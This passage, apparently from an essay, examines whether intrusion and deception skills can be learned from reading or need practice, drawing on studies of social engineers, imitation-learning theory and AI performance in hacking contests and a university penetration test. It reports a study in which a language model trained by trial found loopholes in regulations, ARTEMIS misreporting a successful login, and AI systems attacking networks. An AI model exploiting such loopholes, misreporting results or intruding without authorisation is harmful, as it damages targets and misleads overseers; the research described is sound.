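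Most researchers interviewed small groups of volunteers, and none compared beginners who only read with beginners who also practised. Their findings show what people think they learned from books, practice and colleagues, but not how much each contributed.

### Where an expert looks first

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, watched 16 reverse engineers at work, all with at least three years' experience. Reverse engineers find out what a program does without its source code, often to look for security flaws or to understand malicious software. Each participant chose a program they had recently examined and repeated the work on a shared screen while an interviewer asked about their decisions. The researchers preferred this to an ordinary interview because experts do a lot automatically and leave it out when they describe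 their work from memory.

The participants worked in much the same way. They got a rough overview of the program, scanned the parts that looked promising, and then ran small experiments to test their guesses, which usually sent them back to scanning. One man examining a practice program found a part that counted from 0 to 51 and guessed that it was a deck of cards. A variable called "hold" then made him think of poker, and he stopped reading that part because he had learned enough about it. To make these guesses, he needed to know something about card games as well as computers.

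Fourteen of the 16 people relied first on experience to decide where to look, and 15 recognised what a piece of code did, or what might be wrong with it, because it resembled something they had seen before. When nothing looked familiar, they all used simple strategies, such as starting with the largest blocks of code.

This is close to the Dreyfus brothers' picture of the expert who just sees what matters, but some of these experts could also say what they were looking for. One had a prioritized list of the places where iPhone apps tend to go wrong. Another skipped any block of code that the program referred to a hundred times, because it was probably a routine error check. Several said they couldn't demonstrate certain steps because the details, such as a list of keywords, were confidential. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge, since they could have explained it but had reasons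 not to.

In an earlier project, Votipka and other colleagues interviewed 25 software testers and white-hat hackers, who look for flaws with permission. Votipka (2020), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, concludes that experts and non-experts search for flaws by the same process but differ in the variety of security problems they have come across. If so, beginners mainly lack cases, not a method. That would make the skill easier to teach to a machine, because cases are easier to record than intuition. But interviews can't show that seeing more cases is what makes people skilled, because people who are good at finding flaws will also come across more of them.

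The observational study is also limited because its participants were repeating work they had finished and already knew the outcome. Three had to use practice programs because their real work was secret. Votipka and colleagues counted how many people mentioned or did something, but did not measure whether it helped.

### What learners take from text

The 16 reverse engineers read a lot while they worked, mostly to look up particular facts once they knew what to ask. Ten consulted official documentation, four read online articles about poorly documented systems, and four used question-and-answer sites. Seven searched the web for an unusual number or phrase they had found in the code, since it might identify a standard encryption method.

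Published research may also be a poor guide to what practitioners do. Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve security professionals for *Understanding Hackers' Work*. According to *LLMs as Hackers*, one of their main findings was that security researchers and penetration testers use different methods and tools. Someone who learned hacking from academic papers would presumably learn the researchers' methods better than the penetration testers'.

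Some social engineers seem to learn much of their skill from books. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations* describes a special-effects make-up artist who watched a contest at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, in which entrants try to get information from people over the telephone. She read every book she could find, including ones on influence, psychology, cold calling and body language. Then she entered the contest to test what she had learned, and won on her third attempt.

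Her case could support either side of the online exchange about reading and practice. Reading prepared her to compete, but she had competed twice before she won. We also don't know how many people read the same books and failed, because journalists rarely interview them. Other people learn with hardly any books. Jenny Radcliffe, a professional social engineer, told Tripwire that she was largely self-taught and that nothing was available when she started. She added that the techniques and tools are now easy for anyone to find.

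### Scripts

Criminologists use the word "script" in two senses. In 1994 Derek Cornish proposed describing crimes as scripts that list the offender's steps in order, so that the police and others could see where to intervene. A researcher writes this kind of script after the crime, and the offender may never have thought of the crime that way. The other kind is a text that a fraudster reads from or adapts. It is better evidence of how people learn to deceive, because somebody has written down part of the skill for fraudsters to use.

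Some social engineers write scripts for themselves. Rachel Tobac, who tests companies' defences by deceiving their staff, says in HackerOne's *Hacker Q&A with Rachel Tobac* that she may need over 100 hours of research before she chooses her targets, decides whom to impersonate and scripts the conversations. She had been a special-education teacher, and according to New America's *A Human to Know* she had no technical experience. She improvises when something happens that her scripts don't cover, and she says her experience performing improvised comedy helps her think quickly and build rapport.

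Fraudulent call centres also give new callers scripts that other people wrote, with an opening and answers to common objections. In the share-selling frauds known as boiler rooms, beginners often make the first call and pass anyone who sounds interested to an experienced seller. The organisers have in effect decided that a beginner with a script can find likely victims, but that getting the money takes skill they can't write down.

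None of these studies includes comparable interviews with blackmailers, and the nearest evidence comes from leaks. Conti was a criminal group that locked companies' files and threatened to publish stolen copies unless they paid. In August 2021 a member who was unhappy with his pay published the group's training manuals. Internal messages leaked the following year showed that Conti had salaried staff, with different people writing software, breaking into networks and negotiating with victims. So at least one group wrote down much of an intruder's routine for newcomers, and no member needed the whole skill. The leaks don't show how well someone would have done with the manuals alone, because members could also ask one another for help.

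Scripts and manuals therefore partly support the claim that a person could write the rules down. But they are not algorithms, because a caller still has to recognise which objection the listener is making, much as Ryle's chess player had to see which maxim applied. The writers could leave out how to do this because any adult has learned it from ordinary conversation.

### What they gain by trying

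Thirteen of the 16 reverse engineers tested their guesses by running the program under conditions they chose. One thought he recognised a well-known encryption method in a piece of malicious software. He downloaded a public version of the method to run both on a file of zeros and compare the outputs. He could learn from the comparison, without a teacher, whether he was right or someone had altered the method.

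Courses and contests try to give beginners this kind of practice. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021) looks at how people work out the design of a computer chip. Experts are so scarce that the researchers recruited only one, along with eight students who had taken a 14-week course. The students attempted the same realistic task that the expert solved. This suggests that a few months' training can prepare people to attempt serious work, although the researchers had picked students who did well on the course.

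Many hackers also practise in capture-the-flag contests, where they break into a specially prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Votipka reviewed 30 online hacking exercises, 12 held at set times and 18 available at any time, to assess how well they followed principles of good teaching, such as giving learners practice and useful feedback. He reviewed the exercises rather than the people who did them, so his study can't show how much better anyone became at finding flaws in real software. Contestants also know that there is something to find, whereas someone examining a real program may search for weeks without knowing whether it has a flaw they could use.

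The most detailed evidence on deception comes from a project by Steinmetz, Goe and Pimentel, who interviewed social engineers, security auditors and other information security staff. Pimentel (2022) analysed 54 of these interviews in *Interpersonal dimensions of information security*, including 37 with people who had carried out social engineering themselves. Fifteen participants described doing something illegal, but none belonged to organised crime. Most participants lived in the United States. The researchers found them at professional conferences, by cold-calling security firms and through other participants.

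Many of them remembered their first attempts as miserable. A woman whom Pimentel calls Claire stammered through her first attempt to get into a building, convinced nobody, and vomited afterwards. She was much more confident the second time, which she said let her be more creative and learn what worked. Another participant said repetition had made him less sensitive to the fear of approaching people, so he did bolder things. Some practised by chatting to strangers and trying to get a particular fact out of them, and some took improvisation classes.

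Social engineers said the skills that mattered most to them were controlling their emotions, managing the false story and keeping up a conversation. Controlling their emotions took a surprising amount of effort. One woman said that when she was pretending to have another dull day at work, she had to look bored while full of adrenaline. A man who worked by telephone sometimes had to get up and walk around after nearly being caught on a call. Another researched his false identity in more detail than a call was likely to require, because knowing the details made him comfortable. An auditor said newcomers worried about getting caught even when the client had asked for the test and they were in no danger.

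A failed lie can also teach something specific. A social engineer called Alethe told the podcast Darknet Diaries that she once tried to impress the children at a new school with an invented story. They thought she was an idiot, and she came to see it as a lesson in not adding too much detail. She could have read that advice in a book, but might not have recognised the fault in her own story from that alone.

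All these accounts depend on memory and on what people were willing to tell an interviewer. They also leave out anyone who tried social engineering a few times, hated it and stopped. Those who carried on may have improved with practice or may have had a talent for it from the start, and interviews with them alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### What they pick up from other people

Steinmetz (2015), in *Craft(y)ness*, argued that hacking resembles a craft such as carpentry. He spent time among hackers, analysed written material and found eight features that hacking shares with craftwork. These include an emphasis on skill, a greater interest in the process than in the result, and social life and learning organised like a guild, where apprentices learned alongside masters of the trade. In *Becoming a Hacker*, a study from the same year, he used interviews and observation to examine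 hackers' schooling, parents and first contact with technology and other hackers. He concluded that people become hackers through a process of development rather than by any single act.

These studies are good evidence about how enthusiasts learn from one another, but weak evidence that everyone who breaks into computers has to learn that way. In a news release from Kansas State University, Steinmetz said that people who only want the outcome may not fully count as hackers, because a hacker must enjoy the work as a craftsman does and be dedicated to it. That definition excludes a thief who follows someone else's instructions without caring how they work, even though that thief may still get in.

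Social engineers also use everyday knowledge that they didn't learn from other social engineers. A woman in Pimentel's study avoided posing as a computer technician because she thought people didn't expect a woman in that job, and usually presented herself as an auditor. In another case, a security guard found two men inside a building at two in the morning. One of them said they were from the IT department and had been working late to repair the servers, and apologized if the internet had been slow. The guard replied that he had noticed it was slow earlier, and let them go. The excuse worked because the man had a good idea of what a guard would find ordinary, and because the guard remembered the internet being slow.

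Collins would call most of this collective knowledge. These cases support his view that deception depends on it, but they give less support to his view that a machine couldn't acquire it, because people have written a great deal about who usually does which job and how colleagues excuse themselves when something breaks. The interviews show that social engineers have this knowledge, but having acquired it over a lifetime, they can't say how much came from living among people and how much from books and television.

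How people learn has probably changed since these interviews. Votipka and colleagues spoke to the reverse engineers between October 2018 and January 2019, and the social engineering project ran from 2016 to 2019. Language models could not yet explain code to a beginner or play a suspicious receptionist. Someone starting now could ask a language model for some of the help that earlier learners got from manuals and friends.

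### What practice supplies

Almost everyone in these studies needed practice, but partly for reasons that don't apply to a machine, such as stammering or having to leave their desks after a difficult call. If half of what Claire gained from her first attempt was courage, a program that sends written messages could do without that half.

Practice also provides feedback, though some tasks provide much more than others. A reverse engineer who runs a program to test a guess gets an answer within minutes and can then change one thing and run it again. The program reacts the same way whether a person or another program is testing it, so a machine can practise this part of intrusion just as people do, and probably faster.

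Someone who deceives people can't restart a conversation to find out whether a different opening would have worked. A listener who becomes suspicious may simply hang up without explaining why. Counting successes is a very slow way to learn from such calls. Suppose one story works on 20% of people and another on 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by an ordinary statistical test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there were no difference, a caller would have to try each story on about

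(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290 people.

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. A caller making five calls a day would need almost four months to compare just two stories.

Claire improved after a single attempt, so she can't have learned by comparing success rates. Apart from losing some of her fear, she must have learned from the details of what went wrong, which she interpreted using what she already knew about people. A machine that received only a yes or no after each attempt would need hundreds of attempts to learn one such lesson. It might need far fewer if it could also interpret what the listener said, and unlike a human caller, it could use the results of thousands of other people's conversations.

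It could get that feedback from live attempts, from conversations with simulated people, or from records of earlier attempts that include their outcomes. Records show only other people's mistakes, so a learner who relied on them alone might make a mistake that none of them contained. Alethe's classmates, by contrast, showed her what was wrong with her own story.

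## Whether information alone is enough to learn the skill

A person or a machine could learn to break in or deceive from four sources:

| Source | Intrusion | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | textbooks, reports of software flaws | novels, books on persuasion |
| Records of others acting | logs of past attacks | transcripts of fraudulent calls |
| Trials in a simulator | attacks on a practice network | conversations with a program playing the victim |
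| Trials on real targets | attacks on live systems | attempts on real people |

Descriptions and records count as information alone, because the learner only reads, watches or listens. Trials don't count, even in a simulator, because the learner acts and sees the result.

The line between information and practice is not always sharp, because a complete enough description can give a learner something to practise on. AlphaZero, for example, needed only the rules of chess to practise against itself. This works well for software, since a private copy of a program behaves much as the original does. It works less well for people, because a simulated bank clerk is only as realistic as its makers' information about clerks.

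### A scientist who has read everything

The philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) imagined a scientist called Mary who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the eye and how this leads someone to say that the sky is blue. When she leaves the room and sees colours, she seems to learn something new.

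Jackson used the story against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* sets out his argument in three steps. Mary had all the physical information about colour vision before she left. She still lacked some information about it. So not all information is physical. If he is right, even a complete library would lack some information.

In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis replied that Mary learns no new fact. In his view, knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it, so she gains a set of abilities. Laurence Nemirow gave a similar reply. Philosophers still disagree about this reply, and *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument* (Raymont, 1999) defends Jackson.

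Neither account rules out a machine learning blackmail by reading. A machine that has never felt ashamed would lack either a fact about shame or the ability to imagine it, but a blackmailer needs to predict what the victim will do, and several examples suggest that prediction doesn't require sharing the experience. In Jackson's story, Mary knows exactly why other people say what they say about the sky. In 1958 Herbert Feigl had imagined a Martian with no compassion or piety who could predict everything people said and did at a ceremony for the war dead. There is also a real case, Knut Nordby, a specialist in colour vision who saw no colours at all.

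A defender of human skill could answer that Mary and the Martian have complete information, whereas a blackmailer has only a little. People fill the gaps by asking how they would feel themselves. This is an advantage when evidence is short, but another example from the encyclopedia shows its limits. Marianna, invented by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, moves from a black-and-white room to one with coloured tables and abstract paintings. She has then seen red and blue, but she may still believe that the sky looks red to other people. Similarly, a blackmailer who has felt shame still has to find out what a particular victim is ashamed of.

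### Expertise picked up through talk

In *Interactional Imogen*, Harry Collins (2020) argues that in the right circumstances a competent person from any human group can understand the culture of any other without engaging in its practices, although his view of tacit knowledge might suggest otherwise. Such a person gains what he calls interactional expertise, which is fluency in a group's language and the understanding that comes with it. Collins gained his own understanding of gravitational-wave physics by spending 45 years among the physicists.

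This gives some support to the person in the online exchange who claimed to have learned mostly from reading. But Collins is writing about conversation, and he thinks it differs from reading in ways that matter. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how Collins sent several of the physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one reader said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still decided not to study it further, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, something about the style was wrong, and they thought its kind of argument was long out of date. Collins and Thorne say physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small, closed groups. Language models have only the written record, which contains little of this talk.

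One of their examples shows what a written record can omit. In the early days of a type of gas laser, many scientists worked from circuit diagrams and naturally put a heavy electrical component on the bench, but their lasers did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy the way it mounted the component, upside down and just above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential, though someone could copy the arrangement without knowing why. The explanation became widely known and appeared in print only later.

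Groups of hackers also keep some methods to themselves, so a machine that learned only from text would often learn them late, rather than never. The written record catches up, as it did with the laser, although by then practitioners will have new unwritten tricks. Collins and Thorne expect machines to be able to learn from speech soon, if they cannot already. They think the harder problem is giving a machine structured exposure to the right groups, much like an apprentice's.

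They also suggest that when language models seem to become cleverer, it may be because people have written more or developers have corrected the answers by hand. This could explain better answers to well-known puzzles, but it leaves out training by trial and error, which can reward a program for finding something nobody has written about.

### Why a copy drifts

A machine could also learn from records of experts at work by training to predict what the expert did next, a method called behaviour cloning. Skilled intruders rarely make mistakes, so their logs contain few examples of recovering from them. This weakness doesn't show while the program is only predicting. When it attacks by itself, though, a mistake may put it in a situation that no expert was ever in. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from anything in the logs.

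Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the program's error rate in the situations the expert meets, and T the number of steps in the task. The chance that the program leaves the expert's path at some point is at most Tε, and leaving it can spoil at most T steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

T × Tε = T²ε.

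When mistakes lead to further mistakes, an error rate of 1% over 32 steps gives 32² × 0.01 = 10.24 mistakes. If they did not, the expected number would be 32 × 0.01 = 0.32.

The 10.24 is an upper limit. Suppose the program has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step until it makes one, and then gets every later step wrong. It has a 72% chance of finishing without a mistake, but the expected number of mistakes is about 4.8 because the runs that go wrong contain so many.

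An expert can reduce the problem by correcting the program as it works. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger. The program first learns from records of the expert doing the task. It then tries the task itself, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it got into. The program trains on these answers together with the old records, then repeats the process. This gives it examples of how to continue from its own mistakes. DAgger worked better than earlier methods for steering a car in a racing game and for playing Super Mario Bros.

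Under this kind of training, the total of extra mistakes or other losses is at most roughly uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in situations the program itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, an error rate of 1% over 32 steps gives a bound of roughly 0.32. But if a mistake can ruin the rest of the task even for an expert, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. Correction should help more with finding flaws in software than with telephone fraud, because an expert can restart a private copy of the software but can't restart a telephone call.

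Correction goes beyond information alone because it requires the program to act. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap between copying and correction can vanish, so the bounds do not necessarily rule out relying on records to train a program for long attacks. Their result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the expert's policy is among those the program could learn, and that the program learns one rule for the whole task rather than a separate rule for each step. It also requires training with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises the program for giving a low probability to what the expert actually did.

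Under these assumptions, enough records make it unlikely that the program will leave the expert's path at any point in the task. If the chance of ever leaving it is 1%, and leaving it can spoil at most 32 steps, the expected number of mistakes is at most 32 × 0.01 = 0.32, even without any correction. The number of recorded attempts needed for that 1% doesn't grow with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that copies did no worse on longer tasks. Their results for generating text were broadly similar but less clear.

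The square can return under different assumptions, for instance if the program has to learn a separate rule for each step or if the expert sometimes acts at random. Foster and colleagues think correction probably has practical benefits that existing theory does not describe well, even where their theorem applies.

Logs of an intrusion may come fairly close to meeting the assumptions, because they can include everything the intruder typed and everything the target sent back. They still leave out a private list of keywords, or something the intruder read elsewhere. Transcripts of phone calls are further from meeting the assumptions. A con artist who hears doubt in one voice and not in another may respond differently to the same words. To a program given only the words, the con artist seems to do different things in the same situation.

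### Learning what an action causes

To do better than the people in its records, or to deal with a new kind of target, a program has to predict what each action would cause. It generally can't learn this just by observing what people do.

Suppose a program reads transcripts of 200 sales calls. Half the customers are trusting and half are wary, but the transcripts don't record which are which. Half the trusting customers buy and a tenth of the wary ones do, whatever the seller says. The seller tends to offer a conversation with the manager when a call is going well, and does so with 80 of the trusting customers and 20 of the wary ones.

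Of the 100 customers who get the offer, 40 + 2 = 42 buy. Of the 100 who don't get it, 10 + 8 = 18 buy. The offer appears to more than double sales, although it has no effect. Another million transcripts from the same seller would show the same pattern. If the seller tossed a coin to decide when to make the offer, about 30% of customers would buy either way, and the program could detect that the offer made no difference.

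Text can partly solve this problem because readers can learn from experiments that other people describe. A report of the coin-tossing test would let someone who had never made a sales call learn that the offer was useless. Security writing contains many such reports. A typical account of a software flaw describes the input that made the program fail and the change that fixed it.

A learner can also copy the habit of experimenting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained programs on records of an expert who experimented to find out what affected what, then used the results to reach a goal. The programs did not experiment during training, but when they could act in later tests, they experimented as the expert had, and found and used causal links that had never appeared in the records. Language models could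 also apply such a strategy to new cases after reading a few examples of experiments with explanations.

This applies well to an attacker, because it can act during the attack even if it learned everything beforehand from text. It doesn't need to know in advance how a particular website behaves if it has learned how to find out. How much this helps depends on how many experiments the attacker can run, and it can usually run far fewer on a clerk than on a website.

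### Whether machines gain more from reading or from trying

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains why security skill is hard to train. Public databases list flaws, but complete records of complex attacks on real systems are hard to get, partly because releasing them raises ethical problems. Labelling security examples takes an expert much longer than labelling photographs. Most existing systems have not learned to use specialist security tools. Unusual cases come up often in security, and attackers keep changing their methods, so a program trained on last year's attacks may do badly on this year's.

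The paper argues for a policy and reports no new experiment, but it usefully compares how far each kind of training had got by February 2026. Models trained on security texts were mature and widely available. Programs that guided a language model through steps designed by experts could solve contest challenges and find less serious flaws. Researchers had done little to train models by trial and error to find previously unknown flaws. Zhuo and colleagues think such training is promising because practice networks produce detailed records of attacks and show clearly whether each one worked. If they are right, the shortage of records makes information alone a poor way to learn complex attacks for now, although people could collect more records.

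Giving a model more to read during an attack may not help much. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 attempts by one language model at 15 security challenges. The model had the same tools throughout and tried each challenge three times with each of four sets of documents. With only a short description of the tools, it succeeded in 35 of 45 runs. It succeeded in 37 with lessons from earlier attempts and in 38 with structured guides to common types of attack. With all of this material and some further instructions, about 36,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in total, it succeeded in 39.

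The authors call this a negative result. If the documents had no effect, differences at least as large as those between the four sets would appear by chance about 71% of the time. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. The fullest set raised the success rate by 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. Three runs at the same challenge are also likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than three different challenges would. And the model had little room to improve, since it succeeded in 78% of runs without the guides.

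Chacko and colleagues suggest that the guides added little because the tools gave quick, exact feedback, so the model could see what went wrong and had less need of written advice. In one challenge, the extra reading may have done harm, though three runs with each set of guides are far too few to be sure. The model succeeded in two of three runs with the guides to types of attack, but in only one of three with the fullest set, where lessons from other problems led it to an unsuitable technique.

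Their explanation implies that written guidance should matter more where feedback is slow or vague, as it often is in deception. They cite separate tests in which guides raised success rates by 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering. This fits the explanation, but the two fields differ in many other ways.

The model had learned from an enormous amount of text before anyone gave it a guide, and that text probably covered much of what the guides contained. The comparison therefore tested the value of a little more text. It provides almost no evidence about how the model would have done without the text it was trained on.

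In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating what a model already knows from what it learns by trial. They study hacking in Schneier's wide sense of finding loopholes in systems of rules. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations that authorities had later amended to close loopholes. They then removed the amendments and tested whether a language model would find the loopholes again.

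The model received the rules and the simulator's scoring method, but no instruction to look for loopholes. It wrote a plan in ordinary language, and a second language model predicted what would happen. Training made high-scoring plans more likely. Each time a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it, so the model had to find another way to score. In a case about airline tickets, one plan touched on nine of the ten loopholes that the real amendments had closed. The plan included the well-known trick of buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection.

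After this training, the model had found 61.25% of the known loopholes in the real regulations. The same model without the training, given as many attempts, found 53.75%, so most of what the trained model found did not depend on practice in the simulator. Showing the untrained model each new rule that the simulator added to close an earlier loophole did not help, and it found only 42.81%.

Even the 7.5-point lead may not be entirely a gain in skill. The researchers found the real loopholes in news reports, forums and policy documents, and the model may have been trained on some of the same material before the experiment. In the simulation of drug-patent law, it found loopholes in roughly the order in which the real law had dealt with them, in 2003 and 2013, and then found some that Congress has proposed to close but has not yet closed. Liu and colleagues see this as the experiment's training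 retracing the history of reform, but a model already trained on accounts of that history might produce the same order.

The researchers planted loopholes in the other 40 rule systems, half of them set in invented worlds, so the model was less likely to know the loopholes already. On these systems, the advantage of training disappeared. In the invented worlds, the model trained by trial found 52.10% of the loopholes, while the untrained model found 60.60%. In the more realistic settings, the trained model found 51.95%, and the best method without training found 52.39%.

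Training on the real regulations carried over better. The best version of the model trained on them scored more than 15 points higher on the planted loopholes than models trained directly on planted loopholes, and it also beat every method without training. The result looks somewhat better than it is because this version was picked afterwards as the best of several. Still, it suggests that the model had learned something general about searching for loopholes, because memory of particular regulations is a less likely explanation.

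The starting model mattered too. Liu and colleagues gave the same training to four other language models, which then found between 46% and 52% of the loopholes in the real regulations. All four did worse after training than the main model had done before training.

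## What machines have done at intrusion

Researchers were automating parts of intrusion long before language models could help, but experienced hackers were not impressed. Inverse's *Why Hackers Stay Ahead of Artificial Intelligence*, published before an August 2016 contest, quotes the programmer Eric Raymond saying that no existing AI could emulate "even the most basic hacker skills". He thought nobody could know whether one ever would. Alex Rice, a founder of the security company HackerOne, said that replicating human ingenuity was beyond current understanding.

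Inverse also gave a more specific reason, which is easier to test than a claim about ingenuity. The security specialist Jon Erickson had listed five skills that successful hackers need: programming, reading a processor's own instructions, tracing a program as it runs, reverse engineering, and research. Inverse expected machines to manage the first four but not research, because changing conditions confused them and they could only "poke and prod".

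### Exploits found by search

By then a program had already found flaws in other programs and written exploits for them, which Raymond might have counted as a basic skill. An exploit is an input that uses a flaw, in this case to give an attacker control. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues presented the program in *AEG* (2011). They wrote that, until then, the best way to tell whether a flaw was usable was for a person to think very hard about it.

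Their system searches for an input x that meets two conditions:

unsafe(x) and control(x).

The first condition holds if x makes the program break a safety rule, and the second if the attacker ends up in control. Like the exploit generators that Cho describes, the system works out what must be true of x for the program to reach a certain point, then uses an equation solver to find a value that fits. Suppose a program breaks a safety rule only on numbers above 100 that are divisible by 7, and the attacker gains control only if the number also ends in 9. A solver can find 119 without running the program on the 118 smaller numbers.

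Because programs contain loops, there may be infinitely many paths to check, so the researchers added a third condition that limited the search to inputs likely to be dangerous. A loose version of this condition would rule out no exploits, but they also tried stricter versions that narrowed the search further and could miss some. Accepting some misses for speed was sensible, since no program can analyze every program correctly.

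The system produced 16 working exploits from 14 open-source projects, including two for previously unknown flaws. A leading bug-finding tool of the time found only one of the flaws that the system exploited. But the system needed the source code, and the researchers did not try to get past some common defences. Sean Heelan recalls in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* that he worked on a similar method in 2009. He says the method can succeed against devices with few protections but has too many limitations to be a reasonable way to automate real attacks.

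People had written rules for this part of intrusion that a computer could follow in a reasonable time. The system did not learn from examples, so it has no bearing on whether a machine could learn from text. Like Deep Blue, it worked quite differently from the experts it was meant to replace.

### Mayhem against human teams

The contest Inverse anticipated was the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Seven teams qualified from a field of more than 100 and spent two years preparing their systems. According to Communications of the ACM, the final lasted 96 rounds and ran on an operating system DARPA supplied. The machines had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, repair their own copies and attack their opponents' copies, and their makers could not intervene.

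Researchers had published papers on why programs could not automatically find a certain famous flaw, but one machine found a customised version of it. Some machines also found flaws that the designers had not put there. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points.

Mayhem then entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, against 14 of the world's best human teams. In DARPA's announcement of the winners (2016), programme manager Mike Walker predicted that any finish except last would be shocking. According to the final scores from the organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, close behind the next team's 73,368 but far behind the winners' 113,555. The organisers added that it had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

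In ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Mayhem's builders blamed its result in the human contest on technical problems and the inflexibility of machines. One also recalled that the all-machine final had about 100 programs, mostly easy or of medium difficulty, while the human contest had about a dozen and was much harder. Mayhem's speed would have helped more with many easy programs than with a few hard ones.

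A machine can have basic skills and still finish last against those competitors, so Raymond's judgement looks too harsh even for 2016. But the last-place finish does show that the best hackers could still do things nobody had managed to turn into a procedure.

### Contests with language models

By 2025, language models were competing with human teams in hacking contests. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes two contests organised by Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI. In the first, about 150 human teams and a few AI systems had 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles. Four of the AI systems solved 19, and the best finished in the top 5%, although the strongest human teams kept pace. Some of the top human players credited their success to years of contests and familiarity with common solving techniques. This fits Votipka's conclusion that experts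 differ from non-experts mainly in the variety of problems they have seen.

The second contest had 62 harder tasks and nearly 18,000 human players. The best AI system solved 20 tasks and came 859th, in the top 10% of all teams but only the top 21% of active ones. Many of the tasks required interacting with another machine over a network, but most of the AI systems had been built to work on one computer. People had also given some of the systems a lot of help beforehand. One team spent about 500 hours building its system, and another spent 17 hours improving the instructions it gave to existing ones.

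In the same year, DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven systems looked for flaws in real open-source software and repaired them. The rules prohibited human interaction during the contest, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). The figures in the semi-final a year earlier were 37% and 25%. Each task cost about $152 on average, and AI companies had donated credit for using their models.

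These percentages are for all seven systems combined, so no single system necessarily found 86%. No human teams took part, so we can't tell whether people would have found more. The 18 real flaws that the systems also discovered are in some ways more impressive than the planted ones, because nobody had put them there. But the contest was about defence, and teams scored by proving that a flaw existed and fixing it, which is much less than using one to get through a company's network.

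### Against professionals on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison between AI systems and people in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals worked for up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of each AI system's work. The professionals and the AI systems started from the same kind of computer, with a student's level of access.

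The researchers built a system called ARTEMIS, in which one language model supervises others and gives them separate jobs. Another part of the system checks their findings before it submits them. Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for the technical difficulty of finding and using it. These are some of the results:

| Entrant | Valid findings | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
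| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |

The researchers devised the scoring system themselves, but the version of ARTEMIS that came second overall would still have beaten most of the professionals if the scoring had counted only severity or only difficulty. The top professional had a small advantage, having studied the outside of the network before receiving the starting computer.

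Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS could cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. That was the price of the version using only GPT-5, which beat half the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional.

GPT-5 did better in ARTEMIS than in Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and did worse in a third system than in either. Two other systems refused the task, and one got stuck early. Part of the skill therefore came from people who had written down how to divide the work, keep notes and check results. The models had also learned about computers in training, and nobody had written down everything they learned. AI developers combine training on text with training by trial and error, so the result is good evidence that a feasible algorithm can do this work but weak evidence that reading alone would be enough to learn it.

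ARTEMIS made mistakes that a person would probably have avoided. It sometimes reported that it had logged in when the site had sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found by working through a graphical interface. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that none of the professionals got into. The professionals gave up because modern browsers couldn't open the server's page, but ARTEMIS used text commands and didn't need a browser.

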